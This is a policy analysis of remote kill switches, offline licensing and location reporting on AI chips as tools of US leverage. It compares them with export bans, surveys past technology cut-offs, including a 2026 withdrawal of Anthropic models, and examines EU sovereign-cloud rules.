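Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips imperfectly because a chip can work for years after delivery without passing anything through an American hub, whereas banks send messages through SWIFT every day. An export ban is therefore closer to Hirschman's case of a country that depends on a supplier. Offline licensing, however, would create a hub, because every chip would need a new license each month and the issuer could refuse to provide it.

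AI models already work this way when customers use them through a supplier's servers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies both effects to the most advanced models and describes the hub as a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. Buying chips is one of the main ways a government can reduce its dependence on such services. A licence that needed monthly renewal would bring much of that dependence back.

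### A country with 100,000 chips

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips. Each lasts five years and their ages are evenly spread, so the country normally retires and replaces 20,000 a year. If the United States bans further sales, nothing stops on the first day, but the country can no longer replace the chips it retires. After *t* years, for up to five years, it has:

chips remaining = 100,000 × (1 − *t* ÷ 5)

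The table compares the ban with the other measures. It assumes that without a ban the country keeps replacing its oldest chips, and that each measure also applies to the replacements. The licences' expiry dates are evenly spread over 30 days.

| Measure | Day 1 | Day 30 | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | 99,900 | 98,400 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stop command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
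| Refusal to renew 30-day licences | 96,700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same refusal, but chips fall to 1 percent of their speed | 96,700 | Equivalent of 1,000 | Equivalent of 1,000 | Equivalent of 1,000 |
| Location reporting | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A switch adds much more leverage in a short crisis than in a dispute that lasts for years, because the advantage of a stop command over a ban shrinks with time. In the first year, a stop command deprives the country of 100,000 chip-years of work (a chip-year is one chip working for one year). A ban deprives it of only 10,000, because on average 90,000 chips are still running. The loss from the stop command is therefore about 120 times as large as the loss from the ban in the first month and ten times as large over the first year, but only twice as large over five years, since by then no chips are still running under the ban either.

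Several of the example's assumptions make the ban look harsher than it would be. Countries that have only recently started building large data centres have mostly new chips. If a country had bought all its chips in the past two years, none would reach the end of a five-year life for another three years. Owners usually retire chips because newer ones are more economical, not because the old ones break, so they could keep old chips running for longer. At the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate that one American computing centre reported, the country in the example would lose only 450 chips in the first year. The oldest chips are also the slowest, so losing the oldest fifth would remove less than a fifth of the computing power.

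A ban looks much worse if the country wants to keep up with others. If its competitors double their computing power every year, the country's computing power relative to theirs would fall to 40 percent of its former level after one year, when it has 80,000 chips, and to 15 percent after two. A government that wants to train leading AI models might therefore give in to a ban long before its data centres emptied.

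The figures for the switch apply only if every chip has a working switch, the owner can't break it, and a stop command reaches every machine. If all new chips had a switch from 2028, only 20,000 of the buyer's 100,000 chips would have one after a year and 40,000 after two. The United States would gain this leverage gradually, as the buyer replaced its older chips.

### How the measures differ as threats

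| Measure | Speed | Precision | Reversibility | Deniability | Buyer's time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | Years for the full effect | A country, a company or a type of chip | Sales can resume, but deliveries may take months | Low for a published rule, higher for a slow licence decision | Years |
| Stop command | Immediate | Single chips, if each has its own key | Quick, if the chip accepts a restart command | Low, because the signed command is evidence | None |
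| Refusal to renew 30-day licences | Up to 30 days | Single chips | Quick, once new licences arrive | High at first, because a refusal looks like a delay | Up to 30 days, or longer with stored licences |
| Throttling | Immediate once triggered | Single chips | Quick | High if the slowdown is mild | None, and the buyer may not notice at first |
| Location reporting | No effect on the chips | Single chips or sites | Nothing to restart, but others keep the information | Low if the buyer knows about the reports | Until someone acts on a report |

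A switch could be much more precise than a ban. Because each licence in Petrie's design covers one chip, a regulator could stop 2,000 chips at a defence ministry and leave those in hospitals running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an authority with such discretionary powers could arbitrarily restrict particular users' chips. It also describes a less precise mechanism, whose operators could influence where chips work without singling out individual devices.

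A precise switch might not make a foreign buyer safer than a blunt one. A blunt switch would do more harm if Washington used it, because it would stop hospitals and banks along with the intended target, but American officials would probably hesitate longer to use it for that reason. They might use a precise switch more readily, because it would let them punish one ministry with little diplomatic damage.

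A threat to disable chips is more useful if the seller can turn them back on. A buyer that expects its chips to stay dead whatever it does gains nothing by giving way. A licence issuer can offer to restore service the same day. Some designs can't be reversed, such as one that Ansari describes, in which a chip permanently disables itself by blowing tiny fuses when it detects physical tampering. That might deter smugglers, but it would be a poor bargaining tool, and a false alarm would destroy an honest buyer's chip.

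Deniability has drawbacks for the supplier too. The supplier could avoid a public quarrel by blaming a slow renewal on a backlog, but a buyer who believed this would not change its policy. To win a concession, officials would have to hint in private at the real reason, and the buyer could then publish the hint. Deniability is therefore more useful for quietly weakening a country's computing power than for extracting a concession.

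The time a buyer has to respond limits which alternatives it can use. In thirty days it could rent computing power abroad but not build a new data centre. After a stop command, it would have only the alternatives it had already prepared.

### Would Washington carry out the threat?

A buyer has little reason to give way if it thinks the supplier is bluffing. Using a switch against one customer would alarm all the others, and American chip makers depend on sales around the world. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks that European fears are overblown for this reason and that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

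Reiners writes mainly about AI models, but the argument applies to chips too. The US government could impose tariffs, delay a shipment of chips or withhold help that a partner wants. In 1991, for example, it delayed $10 billion in loan guarantees for Israel in a dispute over settlement building. It approved them the next year, after a new Israeli government agreed to restrict construction. American officials also worry about losing chip customers. Reiners points out that the administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because it feared losing that market to Huawei.

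These are good reasons to think that Washington would rarely use a switch against an ally. But an unlikely threat can still work if the damage would be great enough. A buyer that compares only expected costs gives way when:

probability that the supplier acts × loss if it does > cost of giving way

If the work of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example is worth $2 per chip-hour, a ban would cost the country about $175 million in the first year and a stop command about $1.75 billion. Suppose the United States asks the country to drop a Chinese telecoms supplier, which would cost $100 million. The country should give in to the threat of a ban only if it thinks the chance of one is above 57 percent, but it should give in to the threat of a stop command if it thinks the chance is above about 6 percent.

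This calculation assumes the chips would stay off for a year, which is hard to imagine between allies. If the buyer expected Washington to relent after 30 days, its loss would fall to $144 million. The threat would then be weaker than that of a year-long ban, unless the chips ran services worth far more than their rental price. A tax office or hospital network, for example, might be unable to tolerate even a few days without them. A switch's leverage therefore depends heavily on what a country uses its chips for and whether it has a backup.

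Washington could also use the switch sparingly. Stopping 1,000 of the 100,000 chips for a week would cost the buyer only $336,000 in rental value, but it would prove that the switch worked and that someone was willing to use it. The supplier could then threaten to stop more. Other customers would still be alarmed if they found out, though probably less than if a whole country's data centres had been shut down.

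The US government might not need to make a threat. A country that knew its chips could be disabled remotely might avoid decisions it expected to annoy Washington, such as a new tax on American technology companies. An ally could be more willing than an adversary to make such concessions, because it expects fewer future conflicts with the United States and so has less reason to fear that one concession will lead to many more demands. Outsiders would find this influence almost impossible to measure, because nobody would announce a policy that a government had decided not to adopt.

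Suspicion can also hurt the supplier, as it did in the H20 affair. No government is known to have disabled another country's AI chips to win a concession, so estimates of how buyers would react are partly guesswork. A switch would probably add considerable leverage over a country that used American chips for essential services and had no alternative to them, but little over one that could wait or buy elsewhere.

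### Pressure on a buyer that has already built

A buyer's bargaining position weakens once it has spent its money. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company can choose among several suppliers before it builds a factory, but once it has built the factory to suit one of them, that supplier can demand better terms. *Political Risk* (Shotts, 2015) applies the same idea to governments that take part of a foreign company's return by changing their policies after it has invested.

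With AI chips, the foreign government could be the investor who gets held up. Suppose it plans a data centre with 100,000 new chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion at an assumed $25,000 each, and the building, power supply and cooling cost another $1.5 billion. The computing is worth about $1.75 billion a year, or $1.4 billion after running costs. Over five years the project brings in $7 billion on a $4 billion investment.

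Before construction, the government would accept extra demands worth up to $3 billion, because beyond that point the project would lose money. After construction, the $4 billion is already spent, so if the supplier can stop the chips, the government is better off meeting demands worth up to $7 billion than losing the data centre's income. The supplier's bargaining power has grown by $4 billion, the amount the government invested. The example ignores interest and whatever the government could recover by selling the site. The demands could concern military bases, trade rules or relations with China rather than money.

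An ordinary export ban gives the supplier much less of this power. The finished data centre would keep earning its $1.4 billion a year, and the government would mainly lose the chance to expand. But buildings and power connections can last for decades, while the chips need replacing every few years. A threat to withhold the next generation of chips would therefore still put part of the investment at risk, though later.

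Buyers can try to protect themselves with a contract that, for example, promises renewals for five years at a fixed price. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, explains that such contracts are always incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance or define every duty in a way a court can enforce. A supplier might keep its promise to issue licences but take three weeks to process each application. Contracts protect buyers even less when the pressure comes from a state. Shotts notes that many usual remedies are hard to apply to governments, which are powerful and often have short time horizons.

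The fear of hold-up can also prevent the investment, which harms the supplier as well. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, calls this a political hold-up problem, in which a state forgoes a productive investment because it would give another state more power to extract political concessions. She found that membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, which had the most reason to fear such pressure. Membership also increased investment in fixed capital. She argues that this is because the WTO helps to enforce agreements, which makes it harder for states to exploit their partners' dependence.

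The WTO would probably give chip buyers less protection, because its rules let governments restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and the United States justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. Without some other guarantee, a buyer offered only chips with switches might build a smaller data centre or keep its older chips for essential work. It might also look to other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski expect this reaction to grow stronger each time a state uses its power over AI.

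## What past cut-offs of technology show

No government is known to have switched off another country's AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from cases where a supplier or its government cut off other technologies that customers had come to rely on.

How a cut-off works depends on what the supplier still controls. A company that runs a service on its own computers, such as email, can close an account within minutes. A company that has sold a machine usually cannot stop it from running, but can withhold the parts and updates that keep it useful. Some machines, however, contain a lock that the maker or dealer can operate remotely.

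### Two AI models withdrawn overnight

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to defend computer systems. By the night of 12 June both were offline worldwide.

The dispute began when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the Trump administration on 11 June that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained national security threat. Anthropic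 did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department letter putting both models under export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter barred every foreign national from using the models, including citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut out everyone, including Americans.

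The company had little reason to expect this. It had told the government about the planned release several times, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody objected. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order making government vetting of new models voluntary, as AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes.

The effect abroad is hard to measure. The British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the loss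 of access as a setback for allies' cyber capabilities. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built essential services on it, and a cut-off after a year of use would have done far more damage. Anthropic's older models also kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Access came back in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for its future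 models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### How one letter was enough

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had often sent such letters to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

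The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he relied on concerns users from a short list of countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It also questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user in Paris who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers, but the export rules do not usually treat the possibility of extracting technology as a release of it.

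Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Several members of Congress asked the department for its legal and factual grounds on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and a legal technology company sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. Legal doubts did not protect foreign users, because Anthropic complied with the controls before disputing them.

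The order also did not need approval from the departments most likely to consider allies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this letter had no interagency review (S&P Global (2026)).

Anthropic could comply within five hours because it ran the service itself, whereas a similar letter to Nvidia could not have stopped the chips in a customer's data centre. If those chips had run on 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, however, a letter forbidding renewals would have stopped about 60 percent of them in the 18 days before Lutnick withdrew the order. The department would also have had a stronger legal basis, because existing export rules already cover such renewals.

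### Coercion or a hasty response?

Reiners describes the order as a knee-jerk response with the only tool the administration had. There is good evidence for this. The letter came within a day of Amazon's warning, harmed American customers as well as foreign ones, and contained no request to any foreign government. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented it as a last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. OpenAI was under pressure too, and limited the release of GPT-5.6 later in June at the government's request.

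The danger seems to have been small. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the only working attack code in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in finding this, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, also thought the response was disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Officials also reportedly suspected that someone in China had gained access to Mythos, though Fortune (2026) notes that their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

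Other evidence points to coercion. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw a product, imposed the controls when the company refused, and lifted them after it made commitments about later models. Kessler then told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary vetting process. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a de facto licensing regime.

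Both readings are probably partly right. Officials seem to have acted hastily over a security scare, and their order put strong pressure on Anthropic, whether or not they intended it to. Nothing published suggests that they wanted a concession from the British, French or Indian government. Foreign users were affected incidentally, which is only partly reassuring for their governments. A government under threat can at least decide whether to give in, but the UK could not have restored Fable to British hospitals any sooner by making a concession.

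*Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European politicians then called for AI of their own, and that in July the State Department instructed its envoys to counter the idea that Washington can remotely switch off American technology abroad. Events in June had shown that Washington can do this to models that run on American companies' servers.

### Email accounts in The Hague and Mumbai

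In February 2025 Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who had sought an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions, imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, made it illegal for Americans to provide Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

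Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost access to its services, but denied ever stopping or suspending services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. It is unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect everyone else's accounts. There is no public sign that an American official asked for the closure. The sanctions made serving Khan a legal risk, which may have been enough reason to close the account.

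The International Criminal Court case is a warning to chip buyers about switches that can stop single chips. One man lost his email while the rest of the court kept working, so the measure did much less harm to Microsoft and Washington than cutting off the whole organisation would have. The court later chose a German alternative to Microsoft's office software.

Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, a large Indian oil refiner, in July 2025, although the United States had not imposed sanctions on it. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49 percent of Nayara, and the European Union put the refiner under sanctions on 18 July. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services, and Nayara's staff lost their email and Teams accounts. EU sanctions do not bind a company in India. Nayara argued that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It switched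 its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

Nayara could recover quickly because the decision lay with a company that did business in India and could reverse it. If Nayara's chips had needed licences from an American regulator, an Indian judge could have ordered Nvidia's local subsidiary to help but could not have forced the regulator to issue them. The case also shows that a buyer has to worry about more than its relations with Washington, because a supplier's cautious legal department can cut off a customer over a third government's rules.

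### A speed limit over Ukraine

In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that their Starshield terminals had stopped working properly above roughly 160 km/h, which disrupted their fastest drones. Starshield is the military version of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that limits on its use were up to the military and the president. He later accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) explains that reports differed on whether the White House, the Pentagon or Musk had initiated the speed restriction.

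Ukraine had the terminals, but they are useless without the satellites, so Starshield is still a service that the supplier runs. This episode is more like a throttled chip than the others are, since the equipment kept working and lost only the performance that mattered most to its users. Even after the users noticed the limit, they could not tell who was responsible, so they did not know whom to lobby. Payment did not protect them either. Constantine (2026), in the strongly critical *Starlink Restrictions on Ukraine Are Destroying American Tech Dominance*, points out that Germany and Poland had paid for Starlink services that supported Ukraine's military operations.

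### Fighter jets that need American support

The United States has openly used a cut-off to win a concession from a partner at least once in recent years. In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between Trump and Ukraine's president, it suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. It resumed both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Trump needed no new law or sanction, because the president could decide how much help to give.

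The suspension made some European politicians ask whether Washington could also ground their American-made F-35 fighter jets. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch, and Belgian and Swiss officials gave similar assurances. Nobody has produced evidence that one exists.

The aircraft depend heavily on the United States in other ways. Their operators use an American-run software system to manage maintenance and order spare parts. An American air base in Florida prepares most allies' mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. If Washington cut off this support, the jets could still fly at first, but their crews would know less and less about the threats around them, and more aircraft would be grounded for lack of parts.

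A fleet of aircraft can take decades to decline after its supplier ends support. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah's government in Iran and cut off support after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept some flying for more than forty years by stripping others, smuggling in parts and making its own. An F-35 would probably not last as long without support, since it relies on much more software.

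Like the F-35, AI chips depend on their maker's support, but they need less of it. The F-35 needs a new data file when an adversary changes its radar, but a chip can run a hospital's existing software without such updates. The threat of losing support has also put off fewer F-35 buyers than the debate of March 2025 might suggest. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason to hesitate over buying the jet, but Britain and Denmark both announced further purchases later that year.

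### Machines with a lock

In the spring of 2022 Russian soldiers stole 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled more than 1,000 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN reported this in May 2022, citing a businessman in the area. He also said that the thieves had found people in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the machines would still bring in some money as spare parts.

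Supporters of disabling smuggled chips want something very similar to the lock used on farm machines stolen from a John Deere dealer. The dealer needed no government order or special legal power to deny thieves the use of its own stock. But the lock was in the machines before anyone stole them, so honest farmers' machines of the same kind presumably have it too. John Deere is not known to have used it against a law-abiding customer for political reasons.

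In December 2023 the security research group Dragon Sector reported that trains made by the Polish company Newag contained code that stopped them from starting after a stay at a rival's repair workshop. The code used geofencing, recognising the workshops by their coordinates. The railways had bought the trains legally, and nobody had told them about any lock. Newag denied installing it and sued the researchers. If the researchers are right, a manufacturer hid a disabling mechanism in expensive equipment for commercial gain. The buyers' specialists found it by studying the machine code, but only after trains had broken down.

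The most valuable machines reported to have a remote lock are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They print the smallest features on advanced chips and can cost more than €200 million each. The Dutch company ASML is their only maker. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan and had told Dutch officials so when they asked what would happen if China invaded. Nobody is known to have used the lock, and neither company confirmed the report at the time. Even without a lock, an invader would struggle to keep the machines running because they need regular servicing.

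A remote lock on ASML's machines does not seem to have caused a quarrel with TSMC, its largest customer, probably because TSMC and the Taiwanese government would not want an invader to have the factories either. A Gulf state or a European government would view an AI chip with a remote off switch quite differently if it thought the switch might be used against it.

### Where AI chips fit

| What the supplier controls | Cases | Time before a cut-off hurts | AI chips in this position |
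|---|---|---|---|
| A service it runs | Anthropic's models, Khan's email, Nayara, Starshield | Minutes to hours | Chips that a customer rents from a cloud company |
| Support for equipment the customer has | F-35, Iran's F-14s | Months to decades | Chips that a customer owns today |
| A lock in the equipment | Farm machines from Melitopol, Polish trains, ASML's machines as reported | Immediate once the lock works | Chips with a kill switch or a geofence |

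A government that buys today's AI chips is therefore in a similar position to an F-35 operator, but depends less on its supplier from day to day. If the chips had a kill switch, the government would be more like a farmer whose combine harvester someone else can lock. Offline licensing would make it almost as dependent on the supplier as an email customer is on the email provider.

Most of the cut-offs here that reached a paying customer involved services, partly because stopping a service is quick, cheap for the supplier and easy to undo. A remote switch or a short licence would make the same true of cutting off chips, so past service cut-offs are probably a better guide than ordinary equipment sales to how suppliers would use these controls. They also give some grounds for optimism, as Anthropic's customers had Fable back after 18 days and Nayara had its email back after eight because the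 suppliers had strong commercial reasons to restore both.

### Threats and refusals that stay private

These cases cannot show how often governments threaten a cut-off without carrying it out. If a threat works, the supplier never has to act, and both sides usually have reasons to keep quiet. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing the country for a deal on critical minerals. The claim became public only through a leak to Reuters, and Musk called the report false.

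Publicity also skews the record the other way, because journalists write about the customer who loses a service and hardly ever about the millions whose service continues through a diplomatic dispute. A company that quietly persuades officials to drop an order leaves as little trace as a successful threat. Nobody can therefore use these few cases to calculate the probability that Washington would disable an ally's chips.

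No government has ordered a lock used against an ally's machines, but this is also weak evidence that governments would hold back, because few machines of strategic importance have had such locks, and most of those were in private hands. The United States had not used export controls to withdraw an AI model either until June 2026.

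## Europe's position

European governments don't want foreign governments to be able to read their data or interrupt their computing services, but they buy most of those services from foreign companies. According to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), Europe imports over 80 percent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three foreign companies hold more than 70 percent of the market. These market figures come from the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law that would set minimum sovereignty standards for the cloud services that public bodies buy.

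In Europe, whether a cloud counts as "sovereign" depends mainly on who owns and runs it, which law applies and where the data stays. The AI chips in sovereign clouds usually come from Nvidia or another American designer.

### How the EU scores a sovereign cloud

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drew up detailed criteria in October 2025 for a contract to supply cloud services to EU institutions. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) scores bidders on eight objectives:

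| Objective | Weight | Examples of what evaluators consider |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who controls the provider, and whether it could keep running if a supplier withdrew support |
| Legal | 10% | Which foreign laws reach the provider |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who holds the encryption keys and where the data stays |
| Operational | 15% | Whether Europeans can run and maintain the service without the foreign vendor |
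| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware, firmware and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | How open the software is, and how independent Europe is in processors |
| Security | 10% | Whether Europeans can monitor, audit and repair the system |
| Environment | 5% | Energy use and recycling |

Bidders also receive a level from 0 to 4 for each of the eight objectives, and their overall level is the lowest of these. At level 2, EU law applies but important foreign dependencies remain. At level 3, foreign parties have only marginal control, and at level 4 the service has no critical foreign dependencies.

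These criteria cover where the chip is made, which country's law governs its firmware and how far Europe depends on foreign processors. But a provider can do badly on all three and still score well. If the factors within each objective counted equally, a provider that scored zero on these three and full marks on everything else would get about 88 percent. According to European Cloud (2026), the Swedish provider Safespring gave itself 86.25 percent while noting the constraints of non-EU hardware.

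In April 2026 the European Commission awarded the contract, worth €180 million over six years, to four groups. According to webhosting.today's *The EU just defined what sovereign cloud means* (2026), level 2 was the minimum, most of the groups reached level 3, and one of them is a Google joint venture. In later guidance on applying its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, the Commission concedes that level 4 is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware, and suggests relaxing that level for now.

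Under the guidance, if a level-2 provider loses access to its underlying technology, the service should continue, but without updates and security fixes. A data centre with today's Nvidia chips would be in that position if Nvidia withdrew its support. If the chips had an off switch or expiring licences, the service might stop, and the provider could fall below the minimum for the contract.

Level 3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity and no exposure of EU member states to foreign export controls. Read literally, this would rule out any service that relies on American AI chips, since US export rules apply to a chip wherever it is. The evaluators presumably did not read it that strictly.

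### Does the proposed cloud law cover chips?

The Commission presented the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, together with a revised Chips Act and two strategy papers. The act will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree. It has four assurance levels, separate from those in the 2025 framework. Every public body would have to buy at least level 1, which providers can certify themselves, while levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) explains that a tourism office could use level 1. A hospital would need level 2 or higher if its government's risk assessment found that its work mattered to public order.

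The detailed criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) put hardware "outside of the scope" of all four levels. The machines must be in the EU, but it does not matter who designed or made them. But firmware is probably covered, because the criteria apply to software, which EU law defines as computer code, and the list of evidence for auditors mentions changes to firmware. A provider could still argue that firmware built into a chip is part of the hardware.

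If auditors do count firmware as software, a provider with American chips would face demanding rules:

- At levels 2 and 3, it must block any remote feature in foreign software that could disrupt a device, including during updates. It must also show auditors the source code of security-relevant foreign components and have a plan for replacing them if a foreign government restricts them. Nvidia does not publish much of this code, so the provider would need its cooperation.
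- At level 4, no foreign company may have effective control over the software's design or maintenance. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for its chips, so a data centre that used them could not qualify.

Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* reports that the top level would effectively require EU-made hardware. The annex contradicts this, but the software rule could have nearly the same result.

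The draft also treats foreign ownership as the main route for foreign pressure. At level 2, a provider under foreign control must show that no foreign government can interrupt its service or make it enforce foreign sanctions. A European-owned provider does not have to show this, even though its chips also fall under US export rules. Auditors would examine the foreign ties of the provider's subcontractors, but a company that only sold it chips would not normally count as a subcontractor. If Nvidia issued monthly licences under a contract with the provider, auditors might well count it as a subcontractor. At level 3 that would usually disqualify the service, because subcontractors must be free of foreign control unless the Commission has approved their home country.

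Other European measures deal with hardware more directly, though none offers a quick replacement for American chips. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, bidders could earn up to 15 of 120 points for "European added value", which includes using European hardware, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The Commission leaves hardware supply-chain risks mainly to a separate revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The new Chips Act would support European production, but Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that this will take years and that AI developers are short of chips now. Contract prices for renting Nvidia chips rose from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour after October 2025, and buyers in such a market cannot easily refuse a chip over objections to its firmware.

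### What a sovereign cloud could promise a hospital

Suppose a French-owned company near Lyon runs 10,000 Nvidia chips. A group of hospitals uses 500 of them to analyse scans, the interior ministry uses 300 to search documents, and businesses rent the rest. The company promises its public customers that their data will stay in the EU, that only Europeans will run the service, that no foreign government can interrupt it, and that it will be available 99.9 percent of the time. The last promise allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

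| Promise | Today's chips | Chips that only report their location | Chips that someone abroad can disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays in the EU | Can keep it | Can keep it if only the chip's identity and location leave | Can keep it if licence requests contain no customer data |
| Only Europeans run the service | Can keep it | Can keep it | Can keep it formally, but a foreigner decides whether the chips work |
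| No foreign government can interrupt the service | Can keep it until many chips need replacing | Same as today | Cannot keep it |
| 99.9 percent availability | Depends mainly on the company | Same as today | Also depends on whoever holds the switch |

A stop command that reached every chip would break the last two promises immediately. One day without service would reduce the month's availability to 96.7 percent. The company could make this much less likely by keeping its GPU servers off the internet, and a level-2 audit would probably require a barrier of this kind anyway.

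Offline licensing would be harder to guard against, since the company could not remove the licence check. Suppose the chips had 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates and the issuer stopped renewing them. After 27 days, 1,000 chips would still run, enough for the hospitals and the ministry if the company moved their work onto those chips and dropped its business customers. A day later it would have only 667 chips for work that needs 800, and it would already have lost most of its income.

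Sharing a cloud would give the ministry some protection against a targeted cut-off. A foreign regulator could not stop the ministry's work by refusing licences for 300 particular chips, because the company could move it to other chips. The regulator would have to stop the whole data centre, including the hospitals' scans, or demand that the company drop the ministry in return for renewing its licences. The company might find that demand very hard to resist.

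The company could also lose business because of the switch before anyone used it. Under the draft law, a provider must report material changes that could affect its audit. A firmware update that added a licence check would probably qualify, and the auditor might withdraw its approval. Hospitals that had to buy level 2 would then need another provider. The company could avoid this for a while by reserving 800 older chips without a switch for its public customers. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $20 million new, and the company would need replacements once they became too slow or began to fail.

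A chip that only reported its location would keep running, but the report could still conflict with European data rules. A reply to a ping contains a signature and no patient data, and the server that times it could be in Lyon. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which foreign neoclouds will have to use, also sends Nvidia data on how busy the chips are. At levels 2 to 4, the draft law forbids providers to send data outside the EU if it was generated by using the service. This includes telemetry, the technical readings from the machines. If Nvidia processed these readings in the United States, the French company might be unable to satisfy both Nvidia and the EU. Nvidia could avoid the conflict by keeping the readings on a European server and giving American auditors only a list of chips and their locations.

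The Chip Security Act could lead the US to keep a record of each chip's user, which could cause a similar problem. The company could probably name itself as the user. If it had to name the ministry, it would reveal who uses the service, which the draft law treats as protected data.

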